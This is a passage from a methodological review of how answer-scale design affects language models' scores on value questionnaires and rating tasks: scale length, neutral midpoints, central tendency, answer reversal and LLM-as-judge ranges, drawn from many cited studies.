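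Going from eleven scale points to two is a much bigger change than going from six to five. The 12-point gap is a good reason to avoid yes/no versions of a value questionnaire, but it is little help in choosing between ordinary scales.

### Deleting an answer

The doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) describes adapting the World Values Survey for language models. Johnson did this work at Google in 2022 with the company's LaMDA and PaLM models. Johnson wrote 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question, obtained the model's probability for every permitted answer, and averaged the results. With ten-point scales, the probabilities were too noisy and unstable to pass basic validity checks.

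Johnson considered merging the ten points into three or four groups, but this would have required arbitrary boundaries and new phrases. According to the thesis, Johnson instead reduced the ten-point scales to a positive and a negative category. However, the listed prompts on abortion and homosexuality have four answers, from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable", so it is unclear how far each scale was shortened.

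The wording of the scale points caused some of the difficulty. The models gave "somewhat important" a higher probability than "moderately important", and gave "rather important" a low probability regardless of its meaning. Each worded point on a scale may therefore add its own bias. LaMDA and PaLM are long retired, and newer models may handle ten points better, but near-synonyms could still be a problem.

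Johnson also found that deleting an answer could change the balance among the remaining ones. The thesis illustrates this with hypothetical figures for a model's answers to the question "How important is family in your life?"

| Answer | Probability with "not at all important" on the list | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| Very important | 84% | 75% |
| Not very important | 7% | 15% |

This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle from choice theory that removing an option should not change the relative probabilities of the remaining ones. Here "very important" goes from 12 times as likely as "not very important" to only 5 times as likely. If the deleted answer had a probability of 2%, the other probabilities should have risen in proportion, from 84% to 85.7% and from 7% to 7.1%.

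The principle is too strict for a rating scale, because the answers have an order. A respondent who can no longer choose "not at all important" will probably choose the nearest remaining answer. "Not very important" should then rise from 7% to 9% and "very important" should stay at 84%, but "very important" falls by nine points. Neither the principle nor a move to the nearest answer can explain why removing an unpopular answer at one end of the scale makes the most popular answer, at the other end, less likely.

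The effect on the score depends on the probability of the remaining answer, "rather important". If this is 7% on the full scale, it must be 10% on the shortened one, and the average normalised score falls from 0.91 to 0.80. About 0.04 of this drop comes from the changed probabilities. The other 0.07 comes from assigning different scores to the same phrases. For instance, "not very important" counts as 0.33 on the four-point scale but as 0 on the three-point scale. Researchers who compare normalised scores across scales of different lengths need to separate these two effects.

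### The same statements on five scale lengths

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) varied the number of scale points more systematically in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. They tested agreement scales with 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points, each in both directions, on three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B). Each model answered every version ten times.

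One part of the study used 360 questions from a test of gender stereotypes. A typical question describes a boy and a girl in a maths class and asks who is bad at maths. The researchers turned the answers into statements, such as "The boy is bad at math", and asked the models to rate how far they agreed. The number of scale points changed how the ratings were distributed along the scale, but had no systematic effect on the bias score. That score measures whether the answers favour stereotypes on balance, so it can stay the same even if individual ratings change.

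When a question's text did not reveal the answer, Merzlyakova and colleagues treated the middle of the scale as correct. The models chose the middle less often on longer scales. Part of this decline is expected by chance, because a model answering at random would choose one of the two central points on a four-point scale half the time, but the single middle point on a nine-point scale only 11% of the time.

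The other part of the study is closer to a value questionnaire. It compared the models' answers to 158 questions about gender from US opinion surveys with the public's answers. The match was much worse on two-point scales than on the others, and results were fairly stable from four points upwards. Gemma leaned towards agreement on the two-point scale, so the direction of the error differed from that in Lu and colleagues' study. A yes/no format can evidently distort answers in either direction, depending on the model and the task.

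This suggests that, for the PVQ and the MFQ, the choice between five and six points matters less than avoiding very short scales. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers combined the ratings of several statements into one distribution before comparing it with the public's answers, which could hide shifts in individual ratings. A value score averages only a few items, so such shifts are more likely to affect it.

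### Grading texts on different ranges

Much of the remaining evidence comes from models that grade texts. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked six models and twelve graduate students to grade the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The items came from six collections covering tasks such as judging summaries, toxic language and moral choices.

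The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one set is consistently higher than the other. The last two columns give the reliability of the average grade within each group.

| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Average difference, as a share of the range | Reliability among people | Reliability among models |
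|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Agreement was highest on 0–5 and lowest on 0–10, but the human graders may account for much of the difference. The models were slightly more consistent with one another on 0–10 than on the other scales, while the human graders were less consistent. Reliability among the six men fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, but it hardly changed among the six women. The best scale also varied by task. For moral choices, the topic closest to values, agreement was highest on 0–5 (0.891) and lowest on 0–10 (0.843). For open-ended chatbot answers, it was highest on 0–10.

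Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale (a grader could give 3.7 on the 0–5 scale), so they tested the range of numbers more than the number of available answers. The 0–5 scale does not always perform best. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) had two models score the persuasion strategies in arguments, and both gave slightly better results on a 1–10 scale than on 1–5 or 1–7.

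*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen rating ranges, from ordinary ones such as 0–5 and 0–100 to odd ones such as 0.74–1.48. In the main experiment, GPT-5 mini graded the same answers on every range, and the researchers converted the grades to a common 0–100 scale. Across six sets of tasks, 14.2% of the grades differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's grade on the 0–5 scale.

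Ordinary ranges caused smaller changes. Replacing 0–5 with 0–10 changed the average grade by between +0.3 and −5.4 points, depending on the task. A ceiling effect could explain why most of these changes were downward, since GPT-5 mini gave the maximum in 79% of cases on the 0–5 scale. A slightly flawed answer may get 5 out of 5 on the shorter scale but 9 out of 10 on the longer one. If the same happens on a value questionnaire, a longer scale would lower a model's highest value scores and bring them closer to the rest.

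The largest changes depended on where a range ended. The ranges 6–7 and 6.2–7.2 are equally wide, but 16% of grades on the first and 82% on the second differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0–100 scale. On the second range, GPT-5 mini usually gave a 7, which converts to 80 out of 100. Telling it to use the maximum for a perfect answer reduced the problem on every task, though much more for mathematics than for open-ended questions.

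Kim and colleagues also compared the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 ranges using other graders. Between the two ranges, 5% of grades moved by more than 10 points for Qwen3.7-Plus, 13% for GPT-5.4 and 99% for Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate test, GPT-5 mini graded the answers of eight models on six ranges. The average grades changed, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. A model's ranking of its own values may be less stable, because a PVQ-RR score covers only three items, whereas each average here covered 500 answers.

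### How far grading resembles rating oneself

Grading a text and answering a value questionnaire both require a model to turn a judgement into a number, so a tendency to favour certain numbers or avoid the maximum could affect questionnaire scores as it affects grades. *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, which included scales of 3, 5, 11 and 21 points, found that a single change in scale design moved the normalised scores of texts by about 0.10 on average.

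A grader has a text to examine and sometimes a correct answer to compare it with. A model answering a value item has neither, so its self-ratings should be more sensitive to the scale. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this, as more grades changed on tasks that required an overall judgement (19.9%) than on those with a verifiable answer (11.8%). In Li and colleagues' study, grades for moral choices were almost the same across scales, with an agreement of 0.958, but agreement was lower for open-ended chatbot answers, at 0.740.

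On the other hand, value questionnaires usually define their answer options. The PVQ defines 6 as "Very much like me", whereas graders in Kim and colleagues' main experiment received only a lowest and a highest number. The PVQ's definition resembles the instruction that made GPT-5 mini's grades more stable. The size of an effect on grading therefore cannot be used to estimate the effect on the PVQ, and it is hard to say whether such an estimate would be too high or too low.

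The finding that models agree best with people on a 0–5 scale applies even less well to value scores. Human grades are a reasonable standard for judging a summary, but people's ratings of their own values are not a standard for a model's values. A scale that brings the model's ratings closer to people's may make the model look more human without measuring its values more accurately.

### What a test on the PVQ or the MFQ would need

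No published study appears to have given models the PVQ or the MFQ with different numbers of scale points. Comparing the MFQ-30 with the MFQ-2 would not isolate the effect of the number of points, because the two questionnaires also differ in their items and foundations. Lee and colleagues used the same six answers for the PVQ-RR and the MFQ-30. Researchers often have good reason to keep the number of points constant. For example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a new questionnaire with the same five-point format as the Big Five Inventory, so that differences between the two could not come from the response scale.

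A direct test would give each model all 57 PVQ-RR items on scales of four, six, eight and ten points. Scales with an even number of points have no neutral midpoint, and labelling only the two ends with the same phrases each time would keep the wording constant. The test would present each scale in both directions. It would also include the standard version, which labels all six points, since results from scales with only their ends labelled may not apply to it.

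They would also need precise ratings, from repeated runs or from the model's probabilities. The study of the new questionnaire asked each item 30 times and averaged the answers. For the seven models with available probabilities, these averages had a 0.999 correlation with the probability-weighted ratings, so either method would work.

The hardest part is working out how much of a change comes from rounding. The earlier rounding calculation assumed that a respondent picks the nearest answer. Sun and colleagues' simulation instead divided most of the range into equal parts, one for each answer. The two rules can give different results for the same position between 0 and 1:

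| Position | Nearest answer, four points | Nearest answer, six points | Equal parts, four points | Equal parts, six points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

For a position of 0.22, going from four points to six lowers the score under one rule and raises it under the other, so a correction based on the wrong rule could make the error worse. Under both rules, rounding can change an item's score by at most 0.20 between the two scales, so rounding alone cannot explain a larger change.

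Rounding can also affect the spread of a profile. If positions are evenly distributed and every answer covers an equal part of the range, the standard deviation of the normalised ratings on *n* points is

√((*n* + 1) / (12(*n* − 1)))

If a model chose every point on the scale equally often and its ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their standard deviation would be 0.37 with four points, 0.34 with six and 0.32 with ten. Shorter scales would then produce slightly more varied ratings even if the model's positions stayed the same.

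For smaller changes, researchers could estimate one position for each item from the model's answers at all four lengths together, then compare the score that each rule predicts at each length with the observed score. If neither rule explains the difference, the number of points has probably changed the model's answers in some other way. They should compare the level, spread and order of the profile separately. A shift in level would be the easiest to detect, because rounding errors largely cancel in an average over 57 varied items, and a change in order would be the hardest.

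## The neutral midpoint

Changing a six-point scale to five or seven points usually adds a middle answer. Respondents may choose it for different reasons, but it gets the same score each time.

### What a middle answer can mean

A middle answer can express at least four things:

- **a neutral position**: the respondent leans to neither side
- **a moderate amount**: the respondent has the quality to a middling degree
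- **"it depends"**: the respondent would say yes in some situations and no in others
- **a way of not answering**: the respondent has no opinion, finds the item unclear or prefers not to reveal a view

In *Stuck in the Middle* (2015), Nadler and colleagues asked people what the midpoint of a scale means. Common replies included "neutral", "equal/both", "unsure", "no opinion" and "don't care". On each of 28 attitude items, more people chose "neither" in the middle of a five-point scale than chose "no opinion" when it followed a four-point scale. In *Middle response functioning in likert-responses to personality items*, Kulas, Stachowski and Haynes found that people also used the middle answer for items that did not apply to them, although this did not harm reliability or validity in their two studies.

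An item about enjoying life or respecting one's parents may not apply to a language model. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) conclude from research on people that a middle answer is no substitute for an explicit option not to answer.

The PVQ and the MFQ differ in what lies at the middle of their scales:

| Scale | Answers at or next to the numerical middle | What the middle means |
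|---|---|---|
| PVQ | "A little like me", "Somewhat like me" | Some likeness |
| MFQ-30, relevance | "Slightly relevant", "Somewhat relevant" | A moderate amount |
| MFQ-30, agreement | "Slightly disagree", "Slightly agree" | Neutrality, but no answer expresses it |
| MFQ-2 | "Moderately describes me" | A moderate amount |

Hoehne and Krebs (2020), in *Mismatching middle options*, distinguish middle answers such as "moderately", which suit a scale that measures the amount of one quality, from "partly/partly", which suits a scale between two opposites. The MFQ-2 measures how well a statement describes the respondent, so "moderately" fits. But a respondent with no view on whether pay should be proportional to contribution has no accurate answer to choose. A model might still choose the third of the five answers because that position is neutral on many other surveys. No available study has tested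 this.

A scale labeled only with numbers doesn't specify which answer is neutral. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models of opinion, notes that many people may treat 5 as the midpoint of a 1–10 rating, although the numerical middle is 5.5. If a model treated 3 as the midpoint of a 1–6 scale, each undecided answer would be half a point below the true middle of 3.5.

### How a neutral answer changes a score

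Suppose a researcher adds "Neither agree nor disagree" to the six agreement answers of the MFQ-30, and a hypothetical model gives ten ratings each for care and loyalty over repeated runs. For care, it chooses "moderately agree" eight times and the neutral answer twice. For loyalty, it chooses "moderately disagree" four times and the neutral answer six times. Without a neutral answer, the neutral ratings might split evenly between "slightly disagree" and "slightly agree", or all go to "slightly agree". The table gives normalised scores.

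| | Six points, undecided ratings split evenly | Six points, undecided ratings all "slightly agree" | Seven points, undecided ratings neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Level | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Gap between care and loyalty | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

If the undecided ratings were split evenly before the neutral answer was added, adding it hardly changes the level. The gap grows from 0.36 to 0.40 only because the other answers get new positions. "Moderately agree" rises from 0.80 to 0.83, and "moderately disagree" falls from 0.20 to 0.17.

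If the undecided ratings had all gone to "slightly agree", the level would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.57 and the gap would have grown from 0.32 to 0.40. Half of that growth again comes from the new positions. The other half comes from the undecided ratings, which each lose 0.1 when they move from "slightly agree" to neutral. Loyalty has more of these ratings, so it loses 0.06 while care loses 0.02, and centring removes only the average of the two losses. If most of the undecided ratings had been about care, this part of the change would have narrowed the gap.

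On the PVQ, the neutral answer "Neither like me nor unlike me" would go between "Not like me" and "A little like me". It would be the third of seven answers, with a normalised score of 0.33, which is below the numerical middle. Adding it would also move "A little like me" from 0.40 to 0.50, so a model that never used the new answer would still get a different score.

Research on people gives no general rule about whether to offer a middle answer. *Middle Alternatives and Measurement Validity* (2020) found that omitting it lowered data quality for some types of question in six telephone surveys. Wachter and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Robert Johns in which a middle answer improved validity on topics where many people are truly neutral but reduced it on polarising ones.

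### Older models and the missing middle

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested how removing a middle option changes models' answers. They took 126 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and wrote each one with and without a middle option. One question asked whether the US military should shrink or grow, with or without the option "Kept about as is". Nine models answered each version 50 times: six versions of Llama 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2 called Solar, and two versions of GPT-3.5.

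Without a middle option, people tend to choose a moderate answer, such as "Reduced somewhat", rather than an extreme one. The researchers therefore measured how much the share of moderate answers rose when they removed the middle option. They also tested whether three kinds of spelling error, which people can read past, changed that share.

| Model | Change in moderate answers without the middle option, in percentage points | Did any spelling error have a significant effect? |
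|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +1.1 (not significant) | No |
| Llama 2 13B | −3.5 | Yes |
| Llama 2 70B | +12.2 | No |
| Llama 2 7B chat | +20.1 | Yes |
| Llama 2 13B chat | +21.3 | Yes |
| Llama 2 70B chat | +26.5 | Yes |
| Solar | +17.5 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +25.0 | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | +2.0 (not significant) | No |

Six of the nine models changed in the same direction as people, but this is weak evidence that they respond as people do. Removing the middle option leaves four, two of which are moderate, so even a model that redistributed its middle answers at random would give more moderate answers. A large rise in moderate answers may mainly mean that the model had often chosen the middle option when it was available. The published formula also counts options B and D as moderate in both versions. D is an extreme answer on a four-option list, so the figures are correct only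 if the researchers relabelled the options before counting.

Tjuatja and colleagues also added a "Don't know" option to the versions that already had a middle option. Adding this option draws some people away from the middle answer. In the models, the share of middle answers fell by at most 4.3 percentage points, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it rose by 11.9. Few of the models' middle answers therefore seem to have stood in for "don't know".

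The researchers also tested GPT-4 but left it out because it gave a valid answer in only about 21 of 50 attempts per question. It gave no valid answers to nearly a quarter of the questions, often starting its reply with "As a language model" instead. All these models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### When models can decline to choose

How often models avoid taking a side depends heavily on the question. Wachter and colleagues collected free-text replies to 105 political statements and had another model sort them into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". ChatGPT 3.5 avoided an answer 92.6% of the time and Llama 3.2 1B 55.0% of the time. Versions of both models that the researchers trained on one-sided political texts avoided an answer between 0.4% and 12.6% of the time. The scheme had no neutral level, so a reply that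 gave both sides of an argument may have counted as avoidance.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, offered neutral answers in a task closer to a value questionnaire. They asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, drawing the pairs from 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The models could pick either value or answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These two neutral answers made up 48.2% to 100% of replies, depending on the model. Gemma 3 4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time, while Qwen3 8B mostly chose "Depends".

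Mahajan and colleagues then compared each model's ranking of the values with a ranking based on its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They left neutral answers out of both rankings and measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model always had to choose. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the abstract comparisons but not to the dilemmas. When models could give neutral answers in both tasks, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below.

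The researchers attribute the rise to neutral answers filtering out weak preferences. This is plausible, but the filter can also remove most of the data. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so if a model is neutral on 90% of them, only about 12 pairs are left to rank all 16 values. The study also treats "Equal Preference" and "Depends" alike, although "Equal Preference" is a judgement about the values and "Depends" may mean that the question is too general to answer.

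*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral option that is plainly a refusal. It tested ten models for social bias by making them choose between two options, for example whether a school should hire Mary or James as a maths teacher, and then added "Prefer not to answer". It measured bias as the difference between the two sides' shares of choices, which is 0% if a model chooses both sides equally often and 100% if it always chooses the same one.

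The models declined to answer 80.5% to 99.7% of the time on the gender-stereotype test that Merzlyakova and colleagues also used, but at most 19.6% of the time on a test that asked them to compare stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. In Marcuzzi and colleagues' results for gender, the neutral option moved 23 of the 50 bias scores by at least five percentage points, including 15 of the 20 scores on the two tests where models declined most often. Most of these changes reduced the measured bias, but some increased it. These results don't support Marcuzzi and colleagues' claim that the neutral option rarely moved the bias score by more than five points.

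The researchers' broader point holds despite this correction, since a model that usually declines to choose can still be biased when it does. Ministral 3 14B declined 85.1% of the time on the gender-stereotype test, yet its bias score was 37.2% with the neutral option and 32.6% without it. The score evidently covers only definite choices, because the model took a side in just 14.9% of its answers and could not otherwise have reached 37.2%. If neutral answers counted as zero bias, the score would be roughly 5.5%.

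A value questionnaire normally counts neutral answers. Suppose a model's definite answers would give benevolence a normalised score of 0.9 and power 0.2, but the model chooses a neutral answer, scored 0.5, in 80% of runs. Benevolence then scores 0.58 and power 0.44, so the gap shrinks from 0.70 to 0.14. Leaving out the neutral answers would restore the gap, but it would also hide the fact that the model usually takes no side.

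### Avoiding the ends of the scale

A scale without a neutral answer can still produce middling ratings if raters avoid its ends. This bias, called central tendency, makes low ratings too high and high ratings too low. Researchers can measure it only if they have a separate estimate of the right answer.

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet to score 597 clock drawings, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment. The scale runs from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (an accurate drawing), and the prompt described all six scores. Each drawing already had a reference score from a human rater.

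GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings with a reference score of 5. The other models showed the same pattern. Some of this shift towards the middle is unavoidable, because errors at the end of a scale can only go in that direction. But only 25.6% of the scores from an image model trained on clock drawings were too close to the middle, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5 also used the top score, but it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings with a reference score of 4 and to only 22 of those with a reference score of 5.

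Better instructions helped only partly. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each score, raised its accuracy on the top drawings from 22% to 52%, but on those at the bottom of the scale only from 35% to 41%. The researchers also removed the medical terms from the prompt, in case they were making the model cautious, but this lowered its accuracy on the top drawings to 5%.

A model could avoid the ends of a scale without favouring its exact middle. In Ansari's random-number experiment, instruction-tuned models nearly always favoured 3 on a range from 1 to 5. For longer ranges, Ansari took a number near the middle and ranked its probability among the other inner numbers, leaving out multiples of five. In tuned models, this number typically ranked above 67% of the others on the range from 1 to 10 but only 41% on the range from 1 to 100. The preference for 3 on a five-point scale may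 have more to do with the number 3, or with avoiding 1 and 5, than with a general preference for midpoints.

Merzlyakova and colleagues found the opposite of central tendency. When a story gave no evidence about whether the boy or the girl was bad at maths, their three small models seldom used the midpoint to avoid taking a side. They often gave strong ratings in both directions, which cancelled out to an average bias near zero. The researchers acknowledge that strong disagreement could be a way of rejecting a statement with no evidence behind it, so a model that strongly disagrees that either child is bad at maths may be refusing to judge.

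These studies are compatible because they gave the models different tasks. "Depends" is a reasonable reply to an abstract question about whether honesty matters more than privacy, and "Prefer not to answer" is a reasonable reply when asked whether to hire Mary or James with no information about either. A clock drawing has a correct score, so the model's rating is judged only by how close it is to that score. The same model could decline most abstract comparisons, favour one group in its few definite hiring decisions and still give a perfect clock a 4.

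The results therefore do not predict how often a model would choose a neutral answer on the PVQ or the MFQ. A PVQ item asks how similar a person is to the respondent, without a second value to weigh against the first, so a model has less reason to answer "it depends" than it does in a comparison. The scale in the clock study has six points and no neutral answer, like those of the PVQ and the MFQ-30. If models also avoid the ends of the scale when they rate themselves, leaving out the midpoint will not prevent a compressed profile.

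### Why a flat profile can look human

The Norwegian MFQ-30 averages that Andersen and Dichas used show why a flat profile, such as the one produced by answering "5" every time in both scale directions, can look so human. The table shows each foundation's average score per item, based on six items, alongside the score of a respondent who always answers 4 ("somewhat relevant" or "slightly agree").

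| Foundation | Norwegian average per item | Always answering 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.45 | 4 | −0.45 |
| Fairness | 4.50 | 4 | −0.50 |
| Loyalty | 3.60 | 4 | +0.40 |
| Authority | 3.67 | 4 | +0.33 |
| Purity | 3.33 | 4 | +0.67 |

The flat profile is never more than 0.67 points from the human average. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is about 2.0, roughly the same as Gemma 4's with a Norwegian persona. If people's scores follow a normal distribution, the flat profile is closer to the Norwegian average than about 84% of Norwegians are.

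The average is moderate because people disagree. Some Norwegians rate purity as very important and others reject it, so their answers average out near the middle of the scale. An individual with definite views is usually further from that average than a respondent with no views. This is why the profiles of the models that failed the attention check were close to the human averages. A respondent who always answers 4 would fail the check too, because a 4 rates being good at math as somewhat relevant to morality.

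Reading ratings from a model's probabilities can also produce a flat profile. If a model gives each of the six digits the same probability, its weighted average is 3.5 on every item. A model that puts all its probability on 1 for half of a foundation's items and on 6 for the other half also averages 3.5 for that foundation, even though it has a strong preference on every item.

Comparing the spread and order of scores shows differences between profiles that the distance misses. The Norwegian averages are 1.17 points higher per item for fairness than for purity, whereas a flat profile has the same score for both. The correlation between a flat profile and the human profile is undefined, because a correlation requires variation in both sets of scores.

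## Which scale choices move scores most

The experiments described so far mostly changed one feature at a time, each with its own models, questions and measure of the effect. Comparing the features requires varying several of them for the same models. A few studies have done this, but with survey questions or ratings of texts rather than the PVQ or the MFQ, and they disagree on which feature matters most.

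### Reversing, adding and removing answers

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, used 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, on topics such as trust in people, confidence in institutions and whether certain acts are morally justifiable. The answer scales had 3 to 10 points, plus "Don't know". They tested nine models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and eight open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each of eleven altered forms, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. The models all date from 2024, so current systems may be more stable.

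For each model and each change, the researchers counted the questions on which the 25 answers had exactly the same distribution as before. Averaging their published figures over the nine models gives this ranking:

| Change | Questions with an identical distribution of answers |
|---|---|
| "Don't know" removed | 54% |
| Plea not to refuse added | 52% |
| Five words of the question replaced with synonyms | 50% |
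| Middle option added or removed | 40% |
| Answers reversed | 37% |
| Question paraphrased | 36% |
| Question paraphrased and answers reversed | 28% |

On average, reversing the answers was the most disruptive single change to the scale, but paraphrasing the question had about the same effect. The effects varied widely between models. After the reversal, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave identical answers to 69% of the questions and Llama 3.2 1B to none.

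Some of these changes are random. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, two sets of 25 runs with the same prompt would have identical counts only about 19% of the time. Rupprecht and colleagues did not report how often repeating the original prompt gave the same distribution, so a low percentage may only mean that a model's answers vary a lot.

Three models (Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 6B) avoid this problem, at least on the ten-point questions, where each gave the same answer in all 25 runs. Across all 62 questions, they gave identical answers to 56% of questions on average after the reversal, 51% after the change to the middle option and 45% after the paraphrase. The gap between reversal and the middle option is small and in the opposite direction from before, so the study does not establish which matters more.

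The figure for the middle option is also hard to interpret. The researchers' chart labels this change "even scale", which fits removing a middle option better than adding one. Only 28% of the distributions stayed identical on three-point questions, which had a middle option to lose. Some of that change was unavoidable, because a model that had chosen the middle answer had to choose another. The figure was 57% on four-point questions. If the "even" version of a four-point question is just the original, that 57% measures random variation and not the effect of adding a neutral answer, which is the change that would matter for the PVQ and the MFQ-30.

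### The pull towards the last answer

All nine models chose the original first answer, such as "Very important", more often when the list was reversed and that answer came last. The increase ranged from 5% to 2,027%, with a median of 82%. The largest was for Llama 3.1 8B, which chose these answers about 21 times as often when they came last. The ratio could be that large only because the model chose them less than 5% of the time when they came first.

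Rupprecht and colleagues call this a recency bias, but they describe the reversal in two ways. In their table of examples, "Very important" moves to the end of the list but keeps the number 1, so only its position changes. In their text, the phrase that moves to the end also receives the highest number, so a preference for high numbers could produce the same result.

In the table's version, the reversal also moved "Don't know" from the end of the list to the start. The share of interviews without a usable answer, which includes "Don't know", fell from 40% to 8% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 19% to 2% for Llama 3.1 8B, but rose from 15% to 28% for the smallest Llama model. For the first two models, the reversal therefore moved many answers onto the scale. This cannot happen on a PVQ or an MFQ without a "Don't know" option, so a reversal might change fewer answers there.

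### The pull towards the middle and the effect of length

Rupprecht and colleagues tested whether models prefer the middle of a scale by comparing each model's average answer with the scale's centre, with and without a middle option. All nine models' averages were closer to the centre on the five-point scale, which has a middle option, than on the four-point scale, by 0.16 to 0.53 points. The preference may be up to half a point stronger than this, because adding a middle option moves every other option half a point further from the centre. For example, a 2 is half a point from the centre of a four-point scale but a full point from the centre of a five-point scale.

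On scales of ten or eleven points, including a middle option moved the scores of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B about 1.1 points closer to the centre, while the scores of three small models moved away from it. The researchers conclude that a middle option consistently moves larger models' scores towards the centre. Their figures only partly support this, since the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Yi 1.5 6B also moved towards the centre at every scale length, and Mistral 7B is a small model.

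Rupprecht and colleagues also found that most models were less likely to repeat their original distribution after a reversal when the scale was longer. On ten-point scales, the smallest models never did. The researchers therefore recommend short scales. But they used different questions at each length, so the topics may explain some of the difference. Two sets of 25 answers also have more ways to differ by chance when there are ten options. The share of distributions that stayed identical did not fall between three-point scales (35%) and four-point scales (39%).

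### Sixteen scales for the same texts

A study of text ratings avoids the problem of different questions by using every scale on the same material. Jo, Kim and Hee, in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, varied three features:

- **format**: the model can give any number within the range, or only whole numbers
- **range**: 3, 5, 11 or 21 points
- **sign**: the scale is centred on 0, as in −5 to +5, or has no negative numbers, as in 0 to 10

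Combining these features gives sixteen scales. Five models released in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, used every scale to rate the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. Each model did this once with a short prompt and once with a detailed scoring guide.

The researchers then compared pairs of scales that differ in only one feature, using two measures. Numerical sensitivity is the average absolute change in the normalised score:

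(1/*N*) Σ |*z*ᵢ,ₛ − *z*ᵢ,ₜ|

Here *z*ᵢ,ₛ and *z*ᵢ,ₜ are the normalised scores of text *i* on scales *s* and *t*, and *N* is the number of texts. Semantic sensitivity is the share of texts that change category between the two scales, where the categories are three equal parts of the range from 0 to 1. A text that moves from 0.32 to 0.35 changes category, but one that moves from 0.70 to 0.95 does not.

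| Feature changed | Average change in normalised score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

A change of 0.098 is about half a point on a 1–6 scale. Some of it may be random, because neither measure subtracts the difference between two runs on the same scale. The three features had almost equal effects. Sign had the smallest effect on the scores and the largest on the categories, so even within this study the ranking depends on the measure.

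Jo and colleagues calculated both measures for every combination of scale pair, task, prompt and model, which gave 1,200 estimates of each. They then worked out what explains the variation among these estimates.

| Source of variation | Numerical sensitivity | Semantic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Scale design | 40.3% | 8.9% |
| Task | 29.7% | 58.9% |
| Combination of scale design and task | 15.8% | 16.0% |
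| Model | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Prompt | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

These percentages describe variation in sensitivity. The 40.3% for scale design means that some changes of scale had much larger effects than others, not that the scale determines 40.3% of a score.

Within that 40.3%, which feature changed (format, range or sign) accounts for only 1.2 percentage points. The lengths of the compared scales account for 17.0 points, and whether they used whole numbers accounts for 13.6. For example, switching between allowing only whole numbers and allowing any number changed scores by 0.146 on three-point scales but only 0.078 on 21-point scales.

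The small share for the model contrasts with the large differences in the World Values Survey study, perhaps because Jo and colleagues used five recent, capable models, while the other study included models with as few as 1 billion parameters. But greater capability did not remove the effect of scale design. Letting the three open models reason for longer reduced the average change in scores by only 0.006 to 0.016, depending on the feature. The detailed scoring guide made almost no difference.

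### Why toxicity ratings changed most

Changing a feature of the scale changed the category of 29% to 40% of toxicity ratings, depending on the feature, compared with 13% to 15% for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment. Sign had the largest effect on toxicity ratings. When models could give any number, 47% to 52% of comments fell into the high category on signed scales, compared with 12% to 22% on unsigned ones.

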